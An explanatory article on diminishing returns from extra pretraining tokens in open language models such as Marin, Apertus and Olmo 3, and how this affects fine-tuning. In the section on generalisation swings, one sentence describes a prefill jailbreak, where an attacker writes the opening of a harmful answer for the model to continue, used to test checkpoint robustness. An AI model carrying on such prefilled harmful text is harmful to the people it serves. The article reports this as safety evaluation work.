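# Diminishing returns from additional pretraining tokens in open language models, and their effect on later fine-tuning

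## Pretraining, tokens and fine-tuning

A language model reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. By choosing one token after another, it can write an answer, a proof or a working program. Developers first pretrain the model, teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage takes by far the longest. Fine-tuning, which many developers call post-training, is all later training on smaller, targeted data.

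Open language models, which anyone can download, have changed little in size since 2023 in the range of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but developers now pretrain them on far more text. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, LLaMA-65B (February 2023) was pretrained on about 1.5 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) on 18 trillion. Researchers disagree about how much the extra tokens improved the models and how they affected later fine-tuning.

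### From raw text to a finished model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of one open model from start to finish. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI, began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then combined web text with scientific papers, code and mathematics to make a training set of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

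The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, which start as random numbers. Training repeats a single step several hundred thousand times. The model receives a batch of text (8 million tokens, in this case) and gives a probability for each next token, then an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) includes a test of what models learn this way. After "The keys on the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", so it has to match the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer noun. The model learns this rule without anyone programming it, because the rule improves its predictions.

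Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. The pretraining loss is the average over text that the developers held back from training, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats means a perplexity of about 7.4, as though the model were guessing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. The loss can never reach zero, because text is never fully predictable.

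The model at the end of pretraining is the base model. The Olmo team ended pretraining with two short extensions of about 100 billion tokens each, one rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other weighted towards long documents. A base model has a grasp of language and facts, but "it does not yet follow instructions", as Meta's Llama Team (2024) writes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

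Olmo 3's fine-tuning began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.25 million example prompts paired with good answers, most of which included written-out reasoning from other models. Preference tuning then used pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem, the checker can compare the final answer with the known one. The three stages together took about 9 days on the team's cluster, compared with about 47 for pretraining and its two extensions.

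Developers judge the finished model by downstream performance, meaning its scores on tasks that people care about. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.1% after the longest run of reinforcement learning. Over the same stretch of training, its score rose by only about one point on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and fell by 2.2 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Such a fall can be a sign of forgetting, in which a model loses abilities during fine-tuning that the base model had. Chance would not explain a fall this large, since Ettinger and colleagues found a typical spread of 0.16 points on PopQA when they repeated their evaluations. Other tests are much noisier, with a spread of 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a one-point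 difference there is very weak evidence of a real change.

Loss and benchmark scores are loosely correlated. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) could predict a model's average error over 17 tasks from its loss, provided the models they compared had the same training data. Error on individual tasks was much harder to predict.

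### Tokens per parameter

A trillion tokens is a lot of training for a small model and rather little for a very large one. Researchers therefore divide the number of pretraining tokens by the number of parameters. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta (2024) pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1,875 tokens per parameter.

The usual yardstick for that number comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the split that gives the lowest pretraining loss for a given budget, which they called compute-optimal. They found it to be near 20 tokens per parameter, or about 205 billion tokens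 for a 10-billion-parameter model. To check the result, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. The optimal ratio is not always 20, however. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, found a much higher one with a different training recipe.

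Pretraining a model on more than the compute-optimal number of tokens is called overtraining. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 160 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B got about 94 times that. Overtraining differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text; an overtrained model's loss on new text normally keeps falling. But overtraining uses training compute inefficiently. By the same rule, the 7.2 × 10²³ operations used to train Llama 3 8B could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, with a lower loss. Meta acknowledged that larger models can match its small ones with less training compute, but it overtrained the small ones because they take much less computation to run. The 77-billion-parameter model would need roughly ten times as much computation for every answer, and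 a popular model gives many answers.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so their ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per parameter across all its parameters and 400 per parameter active at a time.

### The learning rate and its two schedules

How far each training step moves the parameters depends on the learning rate. In its simplest form the rule is

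new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with that parameter. Practical algorithms rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still sets the size of the move. A high rate covers ground quickly and keeps overshooting. A low rate is precise and slow. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) offers a helpful picture, in which the loss is a river valley: large steps make fast progress downstream while bouncing from bank to bank, and a sharp cut in step size at the end stops the bouncing. Most runs accordingly begin with a brief warm-up from zero to the peak rate and finish on a low one. They differ in what happens in between.

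Under a cosine schedule the rate falls throughout. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula, for step t of a run with W warm-up steps and T steps in all:

rate(t) = min + ½ (max − min) × [1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W))].

When a cosine schedule decays to zero, the learning rate is 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through training, 50% halfway, 15% at three quarters and 2% at nine tenths, so the steps near the end are very small.

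The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. In small test models, Hu and colleagues found that the loss dropped suddenly when the decay began and ended equal to or below that of a cosine run. Decaying over the last 10% of tokens was enough in their tests, but 2.5% was too short. The right length seems to vary with the set-up, since *IMU-1* (2026) reports that a 20% decay matched cosine at a loss of 3.125, while a 10% decay gave 3.234.

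The two schedules can give similar results, but they differ in practice when a developer wants to change the length of a run. A cosine schedule has a fixed end point, and Hu and colleagues got the lowest loss only when the cosine reached its minimum exactly as training stopped. To train for longer, a developer must start again or raise the learning rate a second time. Raising it can cause spikes in the loss and some unlearning, according to *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026). A warmup-stable-decay run can resume from just before the decay, at the old high rate. Real runs often don't follow either schedule exactly. The Olmo 3 team planned a cosine over 5 trillion tokens for their 7-billion-parameter model, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they cut the cosine off early, at 5.5 trillion.

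### Intermediate checkpoints

During pretraining, developers regularly save copies of the model, called intermediate checkpoints, partly so they can recover from crashes. A few teams publish them. *Pythia* (2023), a suite of models for research, includes 154 checkpoints per model. Every model received its training text in the same order, so researchers can match any checkpoint with the exact text used to train it. *OLMo* (2024), the first generation of the Olmo models, includes more than 500 checkpoints per model, one for every 1,000 training steps.

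Checkpoints let researchers study the effect of training length with less computation. Training separate models on one, two and three trillion tokens would take six trillion tokens in total, whereas a single three-trillion-token run produces all three as checkpoints. Researchers can also give every checkpoint the same fine-tuning and see which performs best. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

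In a cosine run, a later checkpoint has been trained on more tokens than an earlier one, and its learning rate has also fallen further. A difference between the two could come from either, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison. One remedy, based on the warmup-stable-decay schedule, is to keep the main run at a constant learning rate and, at each length of interest, branch off a copy and give it a short decay, so that each branch is a finished model.

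### What "diminishing returns" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60% of a test correctly after one trillion tokens, and each doubling of the tokens adds 5 points.

| Pretraining tokens | Score | Gain per doubling | Absolute gain per extra trillion | Relative gain in score | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 60% | | | | |
| 2 trillion | 65% | 5 points | 5 points | 8.3% | 12.5% |
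| 4 trillion | 70% | 5 points | 2.5 points | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 8 trillion | 75% | 5 points | 1.25 points | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| 16 trillion | 80% | 5 points | 0.63 points | 6.7% | 20.0% |

Absolute gain is the number of points (or nats) that a given amount of extra training adds. For this model, the gain per extra trillion tokens falls to an eighth of its first value, while the gain per doubling stays constant. Relative gain is the change as a share of the starting value. It shrinks slightly here when measured as a share of the score, but grows as a share of the remaining errors. Depending on the measure, this model's returns can therefore be accurately described as falling steeply, holding steady or improving.

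Training cost rises in step with tokens, so anyone paying for the next trillion will care most about the absolute gain per trillion. Claims of steady progress usually refer to gain per doubling. Meta's statement that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens is one such claim, and it is compatible with a steep fall in the gain from each added trillion. Going from 1 to 15 trillion tokens is almost four doublings, while adding another 15 trillion would be only one. The slowdown is more serious if the gain per doubling also shrinks.

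### Three views on how long to pretrain

One view is that developers should keep pretraining small models for longer, since the models go on improving and stay cheap to run.

Others would move the compute into larger models and new data once the gains from more tokens slow down.

A third group argues for stopping pretraining earlier, because long pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune and can leave the fine-tuned model worse. Springer and colleagues named this effect catastrophic overtraining.

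## What open models gained between one and fifteen trillion tokens

Views about how long to pretrain are based on how many tokens developers have used for models of a given size and how the scores changed. Many developers publish their token counts, but the effect of additional tokens on scores is hard to isolate. Models trained on more tokens usually came later, with cleaner data and better training recipes, and scores within a single run also reflect changes in data and learning rate during training.

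### Token counts from 2023 to 2026

Meta pretrained the first Llama 7B on one trillion tokens in early 2023. Amber 7B, which the LLM360 research group published with its data and checkpoints at the end of that year, was pretrained on about 1.25 trillion, and Llama 2 7B on two trillion. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, was pretrained on 15 trillion.

Later reports give similar token counts. *Apertus* (2025) describes two Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The Marin project, an open effort at Stanford University, trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 12.7 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 trillion for two small mixture-of-experts models and 17 trillion for a large one. For the newest models in the list, described in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues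 (2026) continued pretraining the finished Apertus models, adding about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger.

The table uses rounded model sizes. For the Trinity models, the figures in brackets count only the parameters active on any one token.

| Model | Release or report | Parameters (billions) | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
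| Llama 1 7B | February 2023 | 7 | 1 | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 | 2 | 290 |
| Amber 7B | December 2023 | 7 | about 1.25 | 180 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 |
| MAP-Neo 7B | May 2024 | 7 | 4.5 | 640 |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 7 | about 4 | 570 |
| Marin 8B | May 2025 | 8 | 12.7 | 1,590 |
| SmolLM3 3B | July 2025 | 3 | about 11 | 3,700 |
| Apertus 8B | September 2025 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 |
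| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 | 15 | 210 |
| Olmo 3 7B | November 2025 | 7 | 5.9 | 850 |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 | 5.5 | 170 |
| Trinity Nano | February 2026 | 6 (1) | 10 | 1,700 (10,000) |
| Trinity Mini | February 2026 | 26 (3) | 10 | 380 (3,300) |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 400 (13) | 17 | 43 (1,300) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | October 2026 | 8 | about 19 | 2,400 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | October 2026 | 70 | about 17 | 240 |

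Pretraining token counts jumped sharply with Llama 3 and have not climbed much since. The 19 trillion tokens for Apertus 1.5 8B are not all text, since about 1.6 trillion of the new tokens were images and audio with their captions and transcripts.

The amount of text in a token also varies slightly between models. Sirovatka and colleagues measured 4.84 bytes of English web text per token for the Trinity tokenizer and 4.73 for Llama 3's, a gap of about 2% that hardly matters here. On Korean the gap was 25% in the other direction, so token counts for multilingual models call for a little more caution.

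### Several models, one harness

A harness is the software that runs a test on a model and grades the answers, and its settings can change a score by several points. Comparisons are therefore safest when one team runs many models through the same harness, as the Marin team did for five open base models. In the table below, each MMLU prompt begins with five solved examples ("5-shot"). In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. The average covers 19 tests.

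| Base model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber 7B | about 1.25 | 26.6 | 73.9 | 4.4 | 48.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.9 | 81.7 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 4.5 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 48.0 | 59.5 |
| Marin 8B | 12.7 | 67.6 | 83.6 | 61.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 66.4 | 81.9 | 56.8 | 65.3 |

MMLU scores probably exaggerate how sharply returns fall after four trillion tokens. They rise by 37 points from Amber to OLMo 2 and by less than four from OLMo 2 to Marin. But Amber's score of 26.6 is barely above the 25 that random guessing would score on MMLU's four-option questions. Amber also scored 20.6 on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options would score 20, but it scored 74.7 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The harness scores MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability the model gives to an answer's letter, and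 ARC and HellaSwag by the probability it gives to the answer's text. Amber had probably learned a fair amount of the relevant knowledge without learning to connect answers to their letters. If so, much of the 37-point gain comes from the answer format, and HellaSwag, where the gap between Amber and OLMo 2 is about 8 points, is a better guide to what changed.

Above four trillion tokens, all the models can handle the format, and the differences in score are small. Llama 3.1 8B, with nearly four times as many tokens as OLMo 2, scored 2.5 points higher on MMLU and 0.4 higher on the average. Marin, with about three times as many tokens as OLMo 2, scored 3.7 points higher on MMLU and 1.7 higher on the average. MAP-Neo, a bilingual English and Chinese model, had slightly more tokens than OLMo 2 but scored 5.7 points lower on MMLU. The two teams' choices of data and recipe therefore made a larger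 difference on MMLU, at about the same token count, than the next eight to eleven trillion tokens did.

GSM8K scores hardly follow the token counts. OLMo 2 has the best score with about a quarter of Llama's tokens, because its developers finished pretraining on a mixture rich in mathematics.

The Marin team warns that questions from many of these tests appear in the web corpora that open developers use, including several that went into Marin. Meta found the same problem in Llama 3's data. Contamination probably inflates the scores of the longer runs somewhat more, because a model trained on more web text is more likely to have trained on test questions. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for these five models.

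A second comparison of base models in the *Apertus* report adds tests in other languages. Global-MMLU is a translated version of MMLU, and INCLUDE contains regional exam questions in 44 languages.

| Base model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 60.5 | 41.1 | 33.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | about 11 | 59.7 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 63.4 | 52.1 | 48.8 |
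| Apertus 8B | 15 | 61.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 |

Apertus 8B was trained on eleven trillion more tokens than OLMo 2, but it is only 1.1 points ahead on MMLU in English. Its lead is much larger on two multilingual benchmarks, at 14 points on Global-MMLU and 21 on INCLUDE. About two fifths of the text available for its first training phase was in languages other than English, so the English score alone understates what the extra tokens added.

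Hugging Face's SmolLM3 nearly matches OLMo 2 in English with less than half the parameters and almost three times the training tokens. This suggests that small models benefit from long training, though the training recipe also contributed. Its predecessor SmolLM2 1.7B, also trained on about 11 trillion tokens, scored 47.2. The best small model in the *Apertus* comparison was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 71.9, 8.5 points above Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lead comes from the number of tokens, the data or contamination.

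Scores from different tables also can't be compared directly. Both teams used versions of the same harness, yet OLMo 2 scored 63.9 in one comparison and 60.5 in the other, and Llama 3.1 scored 66.4 and 63.4. Set-up alone changed the scores by about three points, more than Marin 8B gained on MMLU during its last eight trillion tokens.

### Marin 8B from 4.78 to 12.7 trillion tokens

Following a single run removes the differences between teams. It does not remove everything, and in Marin's case it removes rather less than one would like, because the team improvised. It began with the best public data it could find, changed the mixture when that data ran low, and decayed the learning rate twice because more computing time turned up after the first decay. The Marin retrospective divides the run into these phases:

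| Tokens (trillions) | Data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.7 | 93% DCLM Baseline (filtered web text), plus code and mathematics | 0.001, with short periodic decays |
| 2.7 to 3.78 | the same | 0.0017, with larger batches |
| 3.78 to 4.78 | better-filtered web text, papers, mathematics, code | falls from 0.0017 to 0.00017 |
| 4.78 to 11.1 | Nemotron-CC (web text, partly synthetic) and code | back up to 0.0017 |
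| 11.1 to 12.4 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% papers, mathematics, code and question answering | falls from 0.0017 to 0.000017 |
| 12.4 to 12.7 | the same | stays at 0.000017 |

Scores at the end of each decay can be compared. Between 4.78 and 12.7 trillion tokens, 5-shot MMLU rose from 65.3 to 67.6, and MMLU without solved examples rose from 62.5 to 65.9. The test has about 14,000 questions, so chance would account for only a few tenths of a point. The model did get better at MMLU, but slowly. Its 5-shot score rose by an average of 0.3 points per extra trillion tokens, or 1.6 points per doubling of the token count.

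Even that probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens. The first decay stopped at a learning rate ten times higher than the second, and a deeper decay lowers the loss by itself. The team went deeper the second time partly because the earlier checkpoint had been awkward to fine-tune. The loss curve flattened sharply when the learning rate stopped falling, at 12.4 trillion tokens. The team thinks most of the steep improvement just before that came from the falling learning rate, and little from the extra text. The data also differed, and included new datasets that did not exist at the time of the first decay.

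Mathematics is a clearer case. GSM8K rose from 50.9 to 61.3 over the same eight trillion tokens, apparently the strongest evidence for continuing. But the team nearly matched that score by training briefly from the 4.78-trillion checkpoint, with the learning rate held at its low final value and synthetic mathematics added to the mixture. GSM8K reached 61.1, about three questions out of 1,319 below the main run. MATH, a harder set of competition problems, also rose, from 18.4 to 21.1. The main run's final phase included most of the same mathematics data, so even the 61.3 may owe more to a small, well-chosen part of the mixture than to the trillions of tokens around it.

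Other short tests by the Marin team gave similar results. Starting from a mostly trained model, the team ran brief decays in which different sources replaced 30% of the usual data. High-quality sources such as scientific papers and Wikipedia lowered the loss on similar text but did not improve benchmark scores. Scores improved only when half of the replacement was FLAN, a collection of tasks written out as questions and answers. The team thinks this is because papers and encyclopedia articles contain fewer passages laid out like a test than ordinary web text does. A lower loss on high-quality text therefore does not reliably raise MMLU scores, and some of the change in those scores comes from familiarity with the test's layout.

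### The Apertus 8B and Olmo 3 7B curves

The Apertus developers changed the training data in planned stages. Until 7 trillion tokens, Apertus 8B trained on educational web text, text in more than a thousand languages, code and a little mathematics. At 7 trillion, the team tightened the English filter, added more mathematics and, around the same time, doubled the batch size. At 12 trillion, it switched to DCLM-Edu, a smaller and more heavily filtered English set, and kept only the top tenth of the multilingual text by quality. At 13.5 trillion, it began decaying the learning rate and added better code, Wikipedia, translated sentence pairs, and examples of instructions and tasks.

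Each of these changes makes the curve harder to interpret. The training loss jumps when the data mixture changes because some text is more predictable than other text, so losses from different phases are not comparable.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, tested eleven checkpoints from this run on ten MMLU subjects, five that rely more on knowledge (such as anatomy and professional law) and five that rely more on reasoning (such as formal logic and college mathematics). The paper is mainly about the models' internal states, but its published accuracy figures track performance from nearly the start of the run to its end.

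| Apertus 8B checkpoint | Knowledge subjects | Reasoning subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 trillion tokens | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| last one before the change at 12 trillion | 58.1% | 33.5% |
| first one after it | 60.6% | 38.3% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 62.1% | 43.3% |

The knowledge subjects made almost nine tenths of their total gain before the data changed at 12 trillion tokens, and improved slowly after that. The reasoning subjects made more than half of their gain after the change, in roughly the last fifth of the run. With diminishing returns, the gain per token should not increase at the end of a run. The obvious explanation is that the mathematics and code data improved and the learning rate fell at that point. The figures can't separate these two causes, because the last data change and the learning rate decay began at the same token.

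The scores are also noisy, with a standard error of about two points each, because each group has only 480 questions. The 2.5-point change in the knowledge subjects at 12 trillion tokens could easily be chance, but the rise of almost ten points in the reasoning subjects over the last two steps is too large to be easily explained that way.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested seven Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on the same questions. Knowledge scores rose from 28.3% to 58.5% and reasoning scores from 27.9% to 46.0%. The last Olmo checkpoint comes after both final extensions, whose richer data may account for part of the rise. Apertus 8B, trained on about two and a half times as many tokens, ended 3.6 points higher on knowledge and 2.7 points lower on reasoning, but neither gap is much larger than the noise.

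Better training recipes complicate comparisons between models trained in different years. The *Apertus* team replayed the exact sequence of text from the start of OLMo 2's training with its own architecture and optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters). After 20,000 steps, its 7-billion-parameter model had matched OLMo 2's loss with 30% fewer tokens, and its 1-billion-parameter model had done so with 46% fewer. Savings measured so early may not last through a full run. If they did, a 30% saving would be worth about half a doubling of tokens, without any extra training data.

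Better data can be worth much more than additional tokens. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of web text filtered for educational value. It performed about as well as TinyLlama, an earlier model of the same size trained on 2 trillion tokens. When the *Apertus* team tested candidate data sources on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing 30% of the mixture with DCLM-Edu during a final learning-rate decay of 100 billion tokens raised the average score on English tests by one point.

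Apertus 8B's scores jumped when its learning rate began to fall, but Apertus 70B's did not, and the team suspects that it had set the larger model's peak rate too low. When Xu and colleagues continued the run, twice the old peak worked better for the 70B, which supports this explanation. More tokens can also make a model temporarily worse. The 8B's text scores fell by about two points as the extra training began, then recovered during the second phase. Text loss rose mainly because the team raised the learning rate again after its decay had finished, though the new images and audio also interfered. The team had already discarded a first attempt to continue the 8B, which had too high a learning rate and, through a filing error, no mathematics, code or high-quality English web text. Its text loss eventually recovered, but its test scores did not. The released Apertus 1.5 models beat their predecessors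 on nearly every benchmark, but their fine-tuning also changed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the four trillion extra tokens alone.

### Checkpoints against complete runs

All the curves from single runs include checkpoints whose learning rate had not yet finished decaying. Qi and colleagues measured the effect of this by training small models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each through a complete learning-rate schedule, and comparing them with checkpoints saved at the same token counts during a run of 160 billion. They then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics examples. The base score in the table is average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The MATH columns give the share of problems from the two easiest levels that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

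| Tokens | Model | Base score | MATH Level 1, fine-tuned | MATH Level 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | complete run | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion | checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion | complete run | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion | checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints trail the complete runs by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. After fine-tuning, they trail by much more, and at 40 billion tokens the checkpoint solves little more than half as many problems as the complete run. The checkpoints alone would suggest that doubling the pretraining damaged the fine-tuned model, because their Level 2 score drops from 12.6 to 8.7. The complete runs show neither damage nor benefit. These results come from one set of small models with very low scores, and the Level 1 drop between checkpoints, from 11.4 to 9.4, is only nine questions out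 of 437. The gaps between checkpoints and complete runs are too large to dismiss on those grounds.

Differences in learning-rate decay probably distort the base-model curves above only modestly. Every Apertus 8B checkpoint up to 13.5 trillion tokens was saved before the learning rate decayed, which should lower the middle of its curve a little and make the end look steeper than it is. Olmo 3's later checkpoints also benefit from the falling learning rate of its cosine schedule. The problem is far more serious for experiments that fine-tune intermediate checkpoints and compare the results.

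Qi and colleagues also produced a cleaner curve than any large run can, because every point is a finished model and the type of data never changes. They trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on between 10 and 320 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model's base score rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, then gained less than a percentage point by 160 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for longer and levelled off by 320 billion. They estimate that scores saturate at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Llama 1 7B had already reached that ratio, and Llama 3 8B exceeds it more than tenfold.

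That seems at odds with Marin's continued gains at 600 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, and with Meta's view that Llama 3 was still improving at 15 trillion tokens. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. The six in *EvoLM* mostly cover common sense and school science, where Marin's table also shows small differences between models. MMLU, by contrast, tests facts from law, medicine and history that may appear only rarely in the training text. Marin's training data also changed halfway through, which provided new material to learn that a fixed mixture would not.

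### Swings that steady scores can hide

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that benchmark scores can rise smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint while the way a model generalises improves far from steadily. Generalisation here means whether the model applies a rule to a new case or falls back on a surface pattern. They tested Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) with small tests in which a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer.

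In one of these tests, the prompt contains a series of solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question whose answer breaks the sequence. A model that continues the sequence instead of doing the arithmetic gets it wrong. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets, covering sentiment, topics, word problems and general knowledge, stayed steady throughout pretraining.

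Other tests gave similar results. When the prompt gave about 90 harmless biographical details about a historical figure, Olmo 3 32B could name the person around 90% of the time from two trillion tokens onward. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who the person's doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The 7-billion-parameter model's results varied less, often because it was consistently wrong. On a letter-counting test whose solved examples all had the same answer, it scored near zero throughout pretraining.

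Wen and colleagues considered several ordinary explanations for the swings. The swings also appear in the probabilities that the model gives to the right and wrong answers, so they aren't an artefact of scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. One more training step from a checkpoint barely changed the results, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers propose that general and superficial solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training from an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint on text selected to favour one behaviour or the other, and could make the model settle into either.

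The single-step test is weaker than it sounds because the collapse from 81% to 0% took place over 20 billion tokens, or about 2,400 steps at Olmo 3's batch size, and many small updates at a high learning rate can add up to a large change. A short learning-rate decay from each checkpoint would be a stronger test, since it would show whether the finished models differ as much as the unfinished ones. Wen and colleagues also treat the pretraining data as one randomly shuffled stream, which is right for Olmo 3 but not for Apertus, whose data mixture changed several times during the run.

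A checkpoint that scores well on one test also does not necessarily score well on another. Across checkpoints, scores on two film-review datasets had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic tests was close to zero. Correlations were generally higher for the larger models.

Some of the swings carry over into fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues used their small tests to pick two Olmo 3 32B checkpoints, a strong one at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same fine-tuning on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a hard science test, and the later one 29.8%. After a separate round of general fine-tuning, the earlier one also resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, against 21% for the later one. The team chose these two checkpoints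 because they were far apart, so the gap is weak evidence of the typical effect of 0.4 trillion tokens. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also beat the final pretraining checkpoint on both tests. Pretraining beyond 4.5 trillion tokens improved the model on problems like those in the fine-tuning data, but not on GPQA.

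## Why each further trillion tokens buys less

The measured scores are too noisy, and the training runs too irregular, to show exactly how fast the gains from extra tokens shrink. The rate is easier to see in a formula for pretraining loss that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the runs behind their compute-optimal rule. Most later work builds on this formula or tries to correct it.

### The three parts of the loss

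The formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β,

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which researchers adjust until the formula matches the final losses of many real training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however long the training. The data term, B/T^β, is the extra loss from stopping after T tokens, and it is the only term that more pretraining shrinks.

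Adding tokens also shrinks the data term more and more slowly. Doubling the token count T multiplies the term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which removes about 18% of it. The next doubling takes twice as many additional tokens and removes about 18% of a smaller remainder.

The shape of the data term may come from language itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the term's exponent from two measurable properties of text: how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, and how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. Small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia text followed the predicted decay.

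The formula also assumes that no training data is repeated, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. A developer who reached 30 trillion tokens by training on the same 15 trillion twice should expect a smaller gain than the formula predicts.

### Where the ratio of 20 comes from

At a fixed compute budget, a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by about α percent of its value and the data term rises by about β percent of its value. If the fall is larger than the rise, the bigger model is the better choice. The lowest loss comes where the two cancel:

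α × (size term) = β × (data term).

Solving this for 8 billion parameters with the published constants gives about 550 billion tokens, or 69 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula therefore disagreed with their own experiments, since they had taken the figure of 20 tokens per parameter from two other methods. In one of them, they trained models of different sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

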